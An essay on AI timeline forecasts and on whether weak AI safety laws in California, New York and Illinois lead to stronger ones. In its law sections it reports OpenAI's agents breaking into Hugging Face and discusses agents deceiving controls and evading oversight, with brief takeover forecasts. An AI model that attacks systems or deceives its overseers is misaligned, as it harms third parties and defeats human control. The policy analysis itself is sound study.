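The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the group's forecasters expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI.

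In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an easier milestone, reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. At that point Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

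They had also begun to rely less on METR's time horizons, which measure how long the tasks AI can complete would take people. Nobody knew what time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder. They preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolate the gain over normal speed. If that gain doubles steadily, a programmer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI today will work twice as fast after one doubling and three times as fast after two.

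METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion. But METR would not have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and its estimate covered only one company. Since one report changed the forecast this much, the next could change it back.

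In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam drew the opposite conclusion from other data. He pointed out that tests with answers a computer can check favour tidy problems over the messy ones of everyday work. He compared the forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff used AI. Between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied.

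Recent mathematical results fit Naam's distinction. In late November, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The result is extraordinary, but mathematics is a field where a computer can check every step. METR's estimate, however, was about Anthropic, while Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company had not published enough detail. Both estimates could be right if Anthropic is ahead of its competitors or uses AI differently.

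In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the prediction precise and explained why its author was sceptical. The predicted period is not over, but a mathematical proof meets only part of the definition.

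In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. If nobody slowed progress, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. By his account, Christiano was more worried and considered an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months.

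If Naam is right, dangerous AI could be much further away. A sceptical grader might then expect it only in 2047, a date invented here to show what a later arrival would mean for the rules.

The table combines these dates with the model and the usual California calendar:

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | New yearly rounds in effect by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | 0 |
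| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | The same, or something close | Probably by the end of 2028 | 0 or 1 |
| Sceptical grader (invented) | Dangerous AI | 2047 | About 20 |

If the AI Futures Project is right, lawmakers have already passed most of the rules that will apply. SB 53 is in force, the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Commission can impose fines under the AI Act. Anthropic's policy no longer contains a general promise to pause. A bill that California's legislature takes up in January 2027 would normally take effect a year later, and a review of the EU code that summer would leave little time to change what companies do.

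Under the model's assumptions, one new round could be in effect by the end of 2028, with a 30 percent chance of a stronger law. By 2047 there would have been about 20 rounds. Legislators would almost certainly have strengthened a weak law at least once, and the chance of reaching a strong law after starting with no law would be 88 percent. It is hard to believe that the chances would stay constant for two decades, but by 2047 today's texts would matter mainly for how they influenced later ones.

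Most graders are unsure which forecast is right. Suppose one gives a 40 percent chance to danger in 2027, 30 percent to late 2028 and 30 percent to 2047. The overall chance of passing a strong law in time is then 29 percent, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that danger is 20 years away. Someone who holds out for a strong law is therefore betting mainly on slow AI progress, unless they expect politics to change suddenly. The immediate effects of a weak law, however small, would help in all three cases.

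Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it fails when events take longer. A campaign that achieves nothing until it wins everything needs too much time, while a weak law with no prospect of improvement fails if events take longer.

### What people conclude from a short deadline

In the dispute over Anthropic's policy, people who agreed that time was short drew very different conclusions. Karnofsky thought Anthropic might reach the next thresholds by early 2028 but could not have the matching security by then without something close to a pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he supported this with RAND's judgment that its highest security level is not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community. He concluded that Anthropic should set goals it could reach in the time available.

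The same facts could support a halt, since a company that can't protect a dangerous model in time could also decide not to build it. Karnofsky rejected this because he expected competitors to continue, and some to see a pause as an opportunity. That is a reason against one company pausing alone, but it doesn't show that the remaining safeguards are enough, and he didn't claim that they were.

In a reply to Karnofsky, Habryka wrote that the ideal time to halt AI development was probably when it reached around the level of capabilities he expected in early 2027. Two years earlier, he would have guessed that this level was more than three years away. Since the world was nowhere near coordinating a global pause within a year, he thought it was right to try to stop as soon as possible. He did not think a short pause would have been useful by itself, but he would have supported one because it would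 have made later pauses more likely.

His reasoning depends on how long coordination takes. If governments need several years to agree on a halt, campaigners have to start well before AI has the capabilities that would justify one, when the evidence of danger will be weaker. His position is consistent, but this timing makes it harder to persuade people of it.

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple drew a third conclusion. In a remark quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he said that voluntary commitments to slow down were a nice idea in 2024, when they might have led to an agreement between countries. He no longer considered this plausible, and thought that in 2026 racing ahead gave most people alive today the best chance of a good outcome. Mowshowitz objected that endorsing this reasoning makes others less willing to make sacrifices for the sake of caution. If he is right,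 giving up on coordination can make an agreement even less likely.

A deliberate slowdown would increase the number of rounds. If a measure delayed dangerous AI by a year when only two rounds remained, the chance of strengthening a weak law would rise from 51 to 66 percent, and the chance of passing a strong one from 19 to 27 percent. Anthropic's six-week training delay could have such an effect only if it carried a bill past the end of a session and competitors also slowed down.

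### Time until political will

Governments may become willing to act long before AI becomes dangerous, or only afterwards. A strong law arrives in time only if the wait for political will, plus the months in the table of lags, is shorter than the time until AI becomes dangerous.

Political will does not grow steadily. Karnofsky recalled that companies adopted the first RSPs a few months after Bengio and Hinton began warning publicly of catastrophe, and shortly before the UK's summit and a US executive order on AI. He thought that anyone who extrapolated from 2023 would have expected a very different 2026.

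He also expected Anthropic's test results to remain ambiguous, and called such a period a "grey zone". He thought most people would see a pause by Anthropic during this period as crying wolf. He left open that a pause to sound the alarm might one day be the best choice, depending on the evidence and the politics at the time.

A visible incident could end the grey zone early, because people would no longer have to infer the danger from ambiguous tests. Suppose an incident raises the yearly chance of a strong law from 10 to 40 percent. One round before the incident and one after it give a 46 percent chance of a strong law, compared with about 41 percent for five rounds without an incident. A grader who expects such a warning can hold out for a strong law even with little time left, but this relies on an accident that is frightening enough to move legislators and still small enough to survive.

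The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a partial test. In late November, *AI #196* reported that senators were calling for action on AI. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reported that in early December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before Congress and Amodei set out five elements he thought AI legislation should include. The attack may have contributed to this activity, but METR's report and the rapid progress of that autumn could also explain it. A bill introduced in December 2026 that moved as fast as SB 53 would take effect in December 2027, at the end of the year in which the AI Futures Project expects its milestone.

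Legislators would also need to know what to put in such a bill. Karnofsky wrote that if political will surged and people asked Anthropic what regulation would keep the risks low, the best he could currently offer was a system inspired by the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines. Developers would have to argue that their risks were low, covering certain topics, but could choose their own methods. He could not yet name the alignment technique or the security measures that a law should require, so a regulator would have to judge each company's argument without a settled standard.

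## Whether weak measures lead to stronger ones

Supporters of weak AI laws hope that legislators will strengthen them in stages. California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on catastrophic AI risk between September 2025 and July 2026, which provides a short record to check this against.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, which published policy recommendations in June 2025. Wiener wrote SB 53 to put them into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

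SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, in place of SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and ban on dangerous releases. The committee noted that the bill did not prescribe particular standards for these disclosures. A company can therefore comply by publishing and following an undemanding framework.

Legislators also weakened SB 53 itself before passing it, in response to opponents. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. An earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, but under the final version the state's technology department only recommends changes to the legislature each year.

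The definition of an incident became narrower too. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report certain events, such as the theft of a model's weights, if the events demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 gives them 15 days, and a theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. Nobody reported a death or injury when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack would probably count under SB 53 only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Even then, the law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke such deception.

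SB 53 is stronger than the vetoed SB 1047 in one respect. The attorney general can fine a large developer for failing to publish its framework or for breaking it, even if nobody is in danger. Under the final text of SB 1047, such a violation could have led only to a court order. But SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, while a first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. SB 53 also gives the attorney general no specific power to ask a court to stop a dangerous model.

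The California rule therefore became weaker in almost every respect between 2024 and 2025. But SB 1047 never became law, so legally SB 53 was a step up from nothing. Lawmakers presented it as a beginning. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the bill's findings, which state that models from smaller companies might become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states.

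### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act, a stronger bill than California's SB 53, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced most of the text with a version of SB 53.

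The final RAISE Act dropped the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. It also has no whistleblower protections or outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It is therefore weaker than SB 53 on whistleblowers.

In other respects New York went further than California. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, to administer the law. These developers cannot operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names the company's main owners and must be renewed at least every two years. The penalty for not filing one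 is $1,000 a day, which would be negligible for a company of this size. The office's power to require further reports and publications is likely to matter more.

On 6 July 2026, ten months after California dropped its audit requirement, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires outside audits. DLA Piper (2026) describes SB 315 as the only AI law in the United States with such a requirement. The audits begin in 2028, two years later than under SB 1047 but two years earlier than in the draft of SB 53.

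In the version the state's Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have no financial interest in the developer, see unredacted documents, and report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on its framework. The developer then publishes the report with redactions. As under SB 1047, the audits check compliance, not whether the framework is strong enough. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, as California does.

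| | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
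| Maximum fine | 10% of the training run's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Fines before harm | Only if danger is imminent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specific power to seek a court order | Yes | No | No | No |
| Change from the previous column | | Mostly weaker | Mostly stronger | Stronger on audits and whistleblowers, weaker on the regulator's powers |

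The leading developers do business in all three states, so the strictest rule on each point will usually apply to them. From January 2027 they will have to report incidents to New York within 72 hours, and from 2028 they will need the audits Illinois requires. Each new law has made the combined requirements somewhat stronger. This is better evidence for the ratchet than any single state's record, but the additions concern only reports, compliance checks and the size of fines. No state has restored the duty of reasonable care or the ban on dangerous releases.

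### How company practice became law

GovAI wrote that company frameworks had served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The RAISE Act's findings support this directly, stating that the major developers had already established safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some did not provide consistent and sufficient information.

The resemblance is clearest in the topics that all three states require a framework to cover. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards based on test results, protection of unreleased model weights, outside evaluators, internal governance and incident response. Most of these come from documents companies had been writing since 2023. Newer topics include the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight.

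Legislators left out the promise to stop. A developer must describe how it reviews its tests and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but it does not have to delay the release if the safeguards fall short. Legislators mostly took the list of topics from company frameworks and let companies decide what to write about each one.

The laws make it somewhat harder for a company to break its own rules, since it can be fined for doing so, but the company can still change those rules. It has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If Anthropic's RSP had been its legal framework in February 2026, when the company dropped its pause commitment, Anthropic would have had to publish its reasons, which it did anyway. The law would have made a difference only if Anthropic had kept the commitment in the text and ignored it.

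The EU code starts from the same kind of framework that companies already used, but adds estimates of risk and, with exceptions, outside evaluation. This makes it stricter than company practice, which the rules in the American states largely follow.

Influence may now also run from law to companies. GovAI noted that the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports appeared broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the EU code require companies to send to regulators. Anthropic may have designed the reports with those requirements in mind, or the reports and the rules may reflect the same ideas about good practice.

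Lawmakers have also started to borrow rules from other governments. A separate Illinois bill proposed that a developer would meet one of the bill's requirements if it had a suitable safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the safety rules under the EU code. If more states did this, a stricter European code could raise American standards without a new vote in each state.

### Movement in the other direction

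Anthropic's revision of its RSP was the clearest retreat among companies, and GovAI noted that many others had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

Governments have retreated too. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reported that the EU had postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems. The duties for most of these systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as hiring, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for systems built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The same law tightened another part of the Act by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

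The delay did not affect the duties behind the code of practice, and the Commission's power to impose fines for breaching them began on schedule. But the delay shows that a binding law can be loosened before it takes effect. Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems is a similar case. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes it as the signature law on the subject, and reports that the state enacted it in May 2024 but delayed it until at least June 2026.

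In the United States, the larger threat to state laws is preemption, in which federal law overrides them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, sought to limit such laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the department might challenge the RAISE Act.

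The order did not stop New York or Illinois from acting. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and the Great American AI Act would do so. DLA Piper reports that under the draft, the federal government would also license organisations to audit the largest developers. A national audit requirement would be stricter than anything in California or New York. Whether the bill would tighten the rules overall depends on which state duties it removed and whether Congress would be more willing than the states to improve the law later.

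Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois prepared for a federal rule by letting developers comply with designated federal requirements instead of the state's, provided these are equivalent or stricter. Under the Senate's text, the federal rule must also require independent audits. This clause would prevent a weak federal standard from replacing the state's by default, but Congress could still override the state law outright.

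In September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that it provided for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. On paper, companies would face external audits sooner under the accord than in Illinois. But like the early RSPs, the accord depends on companies keeping their promises when doing so becomes expensive.

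A grader who expects a ratchet can see the accord as a draft of a federal law. Critics can answer that the accord gives Congress a reason to do nothing, or to override state laws on the grounds that companies already have national rules. In early December, Amodei was still setting out what he thought federal legislation should contain, so it was too early to tell which side was right.

### Evidence from other fields

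Psychologists have studied a small-scale version of the ratchet called the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have agreed to a small request may become more willing to agree to a larger one. In the best-known experiment, published in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front gardens. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17 percent agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had already accepted a small sign on the same subject.

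Later results were much weaker. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman, Cole and colleagues, 1983) combined the results of about 120 experimental groups and found a small average effect. Nearly half of the studies found no effect or one in the opposite direction.

We can infer little about legislatures from these experiments, which usually tested whether one person would do an unpaid favour, often within days of the first request. One common explanation is that people who agree to a small request begin to see themselves as helpful. A legislator who votes for a modest safety law might likewise come to see AI safety as their issue. But elections replace legislators, and companies can organise against the next bill. Even if the effect carried over fully, it would be too small and unreliable to justify confidence in a ratchet.

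The chemical industry is a closer comparison for company frameworks. American chemical manufacturers launched the Responsible Care programme after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members promised to follow codes of practice on safety and pollution, but at first the industry association did not require outside checks or punish members who fell short. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the toxic emissions of members and other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

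Such a comparison can mislead if companies with worse prospects are more likely to join. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent on average compared with similar plants.

These results support critics of RSPs more than critics of the state laws. In both the early programme and the early safety frameworks, companies made public promises without outside checks or penalties. SB 315 adds outside checks and penalties. Some differences also favour the frameworks. Only about a dozen companies have one, journalists and former employees watch those companies closely, and some of the people who wrote the frameworks were worried about catastrophe long before their companies adopted them.

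The chemical studies measured whether self-regulation changed what companies did, not whether it led to stronger laws. But they relied on data from a law that did little except require disclosure. Since the late 1980s, American plants have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register, and without that register researchers could not have compared members with non-members. If the incident reports and audits required by the new AI laws contain enough comparable information, researchers could use them to study safety frameworks in the same way. But New York and Illinois will publish incident data only in anonymised and aggregated form, which would make it hard to compare companies.

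The best evidence that weak measures crowd out stronger ones comes from climate policy. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein ran six experiments, one with people involved in policymaking. Participants who could also support a "nudge" were less likely to support a carbon tax than those asked about the tax alone. The nudge would enrol households in green electricity unless they opted out. The researchers suggested that it gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost.

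Telling participants how little the nudge would achieve removed the effect, and they still supported the nudge. This suggests that a weak AI law does less harm to stronger ones if its supporters are honest about its limits. Admissions like Newsom's that SB 53 did not do enough should help. Claiming that the law had dealt with catastrophic risk would invite the complacency that Eleveld and Jaisimha feared.

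The experiments measured what people said when they compared two policies at once. In AI policy, the weak law usually comes first, and what matters is whether legislators pass a stronger one a year or more later. By then, an incident may have shown them that the first law was not enough. The study makes crowding out plausible but does not estimate how often it happens or how long it lasts.

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known example of a weak rule that governments later strengthened. In 1987 they agreed to halve the use of five ozone-damaging chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to eliminate those chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 wealthier countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Later changes added more chemicals.

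The treaty itself made this easier. Panels of experts had to review the evidence at least every four years. Governments could vote to speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the vote bound every member without a new treaty having to go to each country's parliament. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

It also helped that a few large companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making the chemicals. AI also has few leading developers, but they have no substitute product that would let them give up dangerous capabilities and keep most of their profits. Scientists could also measure the ozone layer directly, whereas Anthropic's tests have left even its own staff unsure how dangerous some models are. The treaty's review and voting procedures carry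 over to AI much better than the reasons governments and companies agreed to use them. The treaty is famous because it succeeded, so a fair test would also have to include agreements that began weak and stayed weak.

### Influence or a common cause

A strong rule may follow a weak one because both result from growing public concern. Governments strengthened the Montreal Protocol as evidence of ozone damage accumulated, and they might have written a strict treaty in 1990 even if they had agreed on nothing in 1987. Interest in AI legislation has also grown. Curl and Rozenshtein report that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. Most of them had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so California's work on SB 53 is unlikely to explain the increase.

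The record does show that California influenced the wording of later laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that California, New York and Illinois used the same core template, and that Illinois closely followed the other two states' definitions and thresholds. But New York and Illinois had no earlier law of their own to build on, and the shared wording does not show that they needed California's example to pass one.

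California's weaker law, SB 53, seems to have weakened a stronger bill in New York. The legislature had already passed the stricter version of the RAISE Act when Hochul negotiated amendments that aligned it with SB 53. This is the clearest sign of crowding out in the AI record, but a supporter of the ratchet can argue that without a California law to copy, Hochul might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and left New York with no law at all. In Illinois, by contrast, SB 53 appears to have given legislators something to build on, since they started from the same template and added audits.

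To tell whether weak laws lead to stronger ones or public concern produces both, researchers would need to compare places where concern was equally high but only some had passed a weak law. Assigning the laws at random would be ideal, but no legislature will agree to that. Narrow votes and unexpected vetoes come closest, because they can leave two states with different laws for reasons that have little to do with how worried their residents are. Researchers could follow both groups of states for several years and record which states adopted a specific standard, such as a duty of reasonable care.

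Suppose, with invented numbers, that six of ten states with a weak law reach a stronger standard within five years. Whether this is evidence for a ratchet depends on how many similar states without a weak law also reach it. If four of ten do, concern about AI or some other shared cause probably explains most of the change, and the weak laws account for about two of the six. If seven do, the weak laws may have hindered stronger ones.

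At present, such a study would have only three states in the group with AI safety laws, California, New York and Illinois. All three are large, have Democratic governors and are unusually interested in regulating technology. Other states can also copy their laws, which blurs the difference between the groups. The 2027 legislative sessions offer a partial test, because every state learned of the attack on Hugging Face at the same time. If the three states respond with much stricter rules than comparable states, their existing laws may have helped. Researchers could check whether they also moved faster on other AI topics, such as deepfakes. If they did, their general interest in regulating AI would be a simpler explanation.

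### Features that make tightening easier

Until such evidence exists, a grader can at least check whether a measure has the features that helped strengthen the Montreal Protocol. Scheduled reviews put the question back on the agenda. A standing regulator collects evidence and employs staff to look for problems. Delegated power lets officials change some rules without a new law, so supporters do not have to win the original fight again.

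| Measure | Scheduled review | Standing regulator | Power to tighten without new legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Yearly updates from 2027 | Existing state agency, with an expert board | Computing thresholds and rules for auditors |
| EU code | Chairs asked for one about every two years | AI Office | Commission can revise the code |
| Company frameworks | Usually regular, set by the company | None | Company can tighten or loosen its own rules |
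| SB 53 | Yearly recommendations from 2027 | Emergency services office, with other duties | None over the main safety duties |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Yearly report from 2028, with any recommended changes | Dedicated office | Further reporting and publication |
| SB 315 | Yearly report from 2029, with any recommended changes | Emergency management agency, with other duties | No general power |

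The EU code has the best combination of features among the three original compromises. The amended SB 1047 was better than its critics acknowledged, because it would have required the state agency to issue new rules by January 2027 and every year afterwards. Inside Global Tech notes that the expert board would have had to approve them. If the agency had missed its first deadline for the computing thresholds, the original thresholds would have stayed in force. SB 53 dropped this power to update the rules, and over several years that loss may matter more than the smaller fine.

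A power to update a rule can also be used to weaken it. California's agency could have raised SB 1047's computing threshold as well as lowered it, just as companies can loosen their own frameworks. The Illinois clause on federal rules is a better model for a ratchet, because it allows only substitutes that are at least as strict.

New York's office has the most useful power of any American regulator in this field, but that power is limited to information. The office can ask a developer for its framework but has no clear authority to order improvements. On 15 May 2026, seven weeks after Hochul signed the amendments, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill to change this. According to the New York State Senate (2026), the bill would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". That would restore part of what the RAISE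 Act lost. The office would have until 1 July 2028 to adopt the standards, but the AI Futures Project expects its Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.
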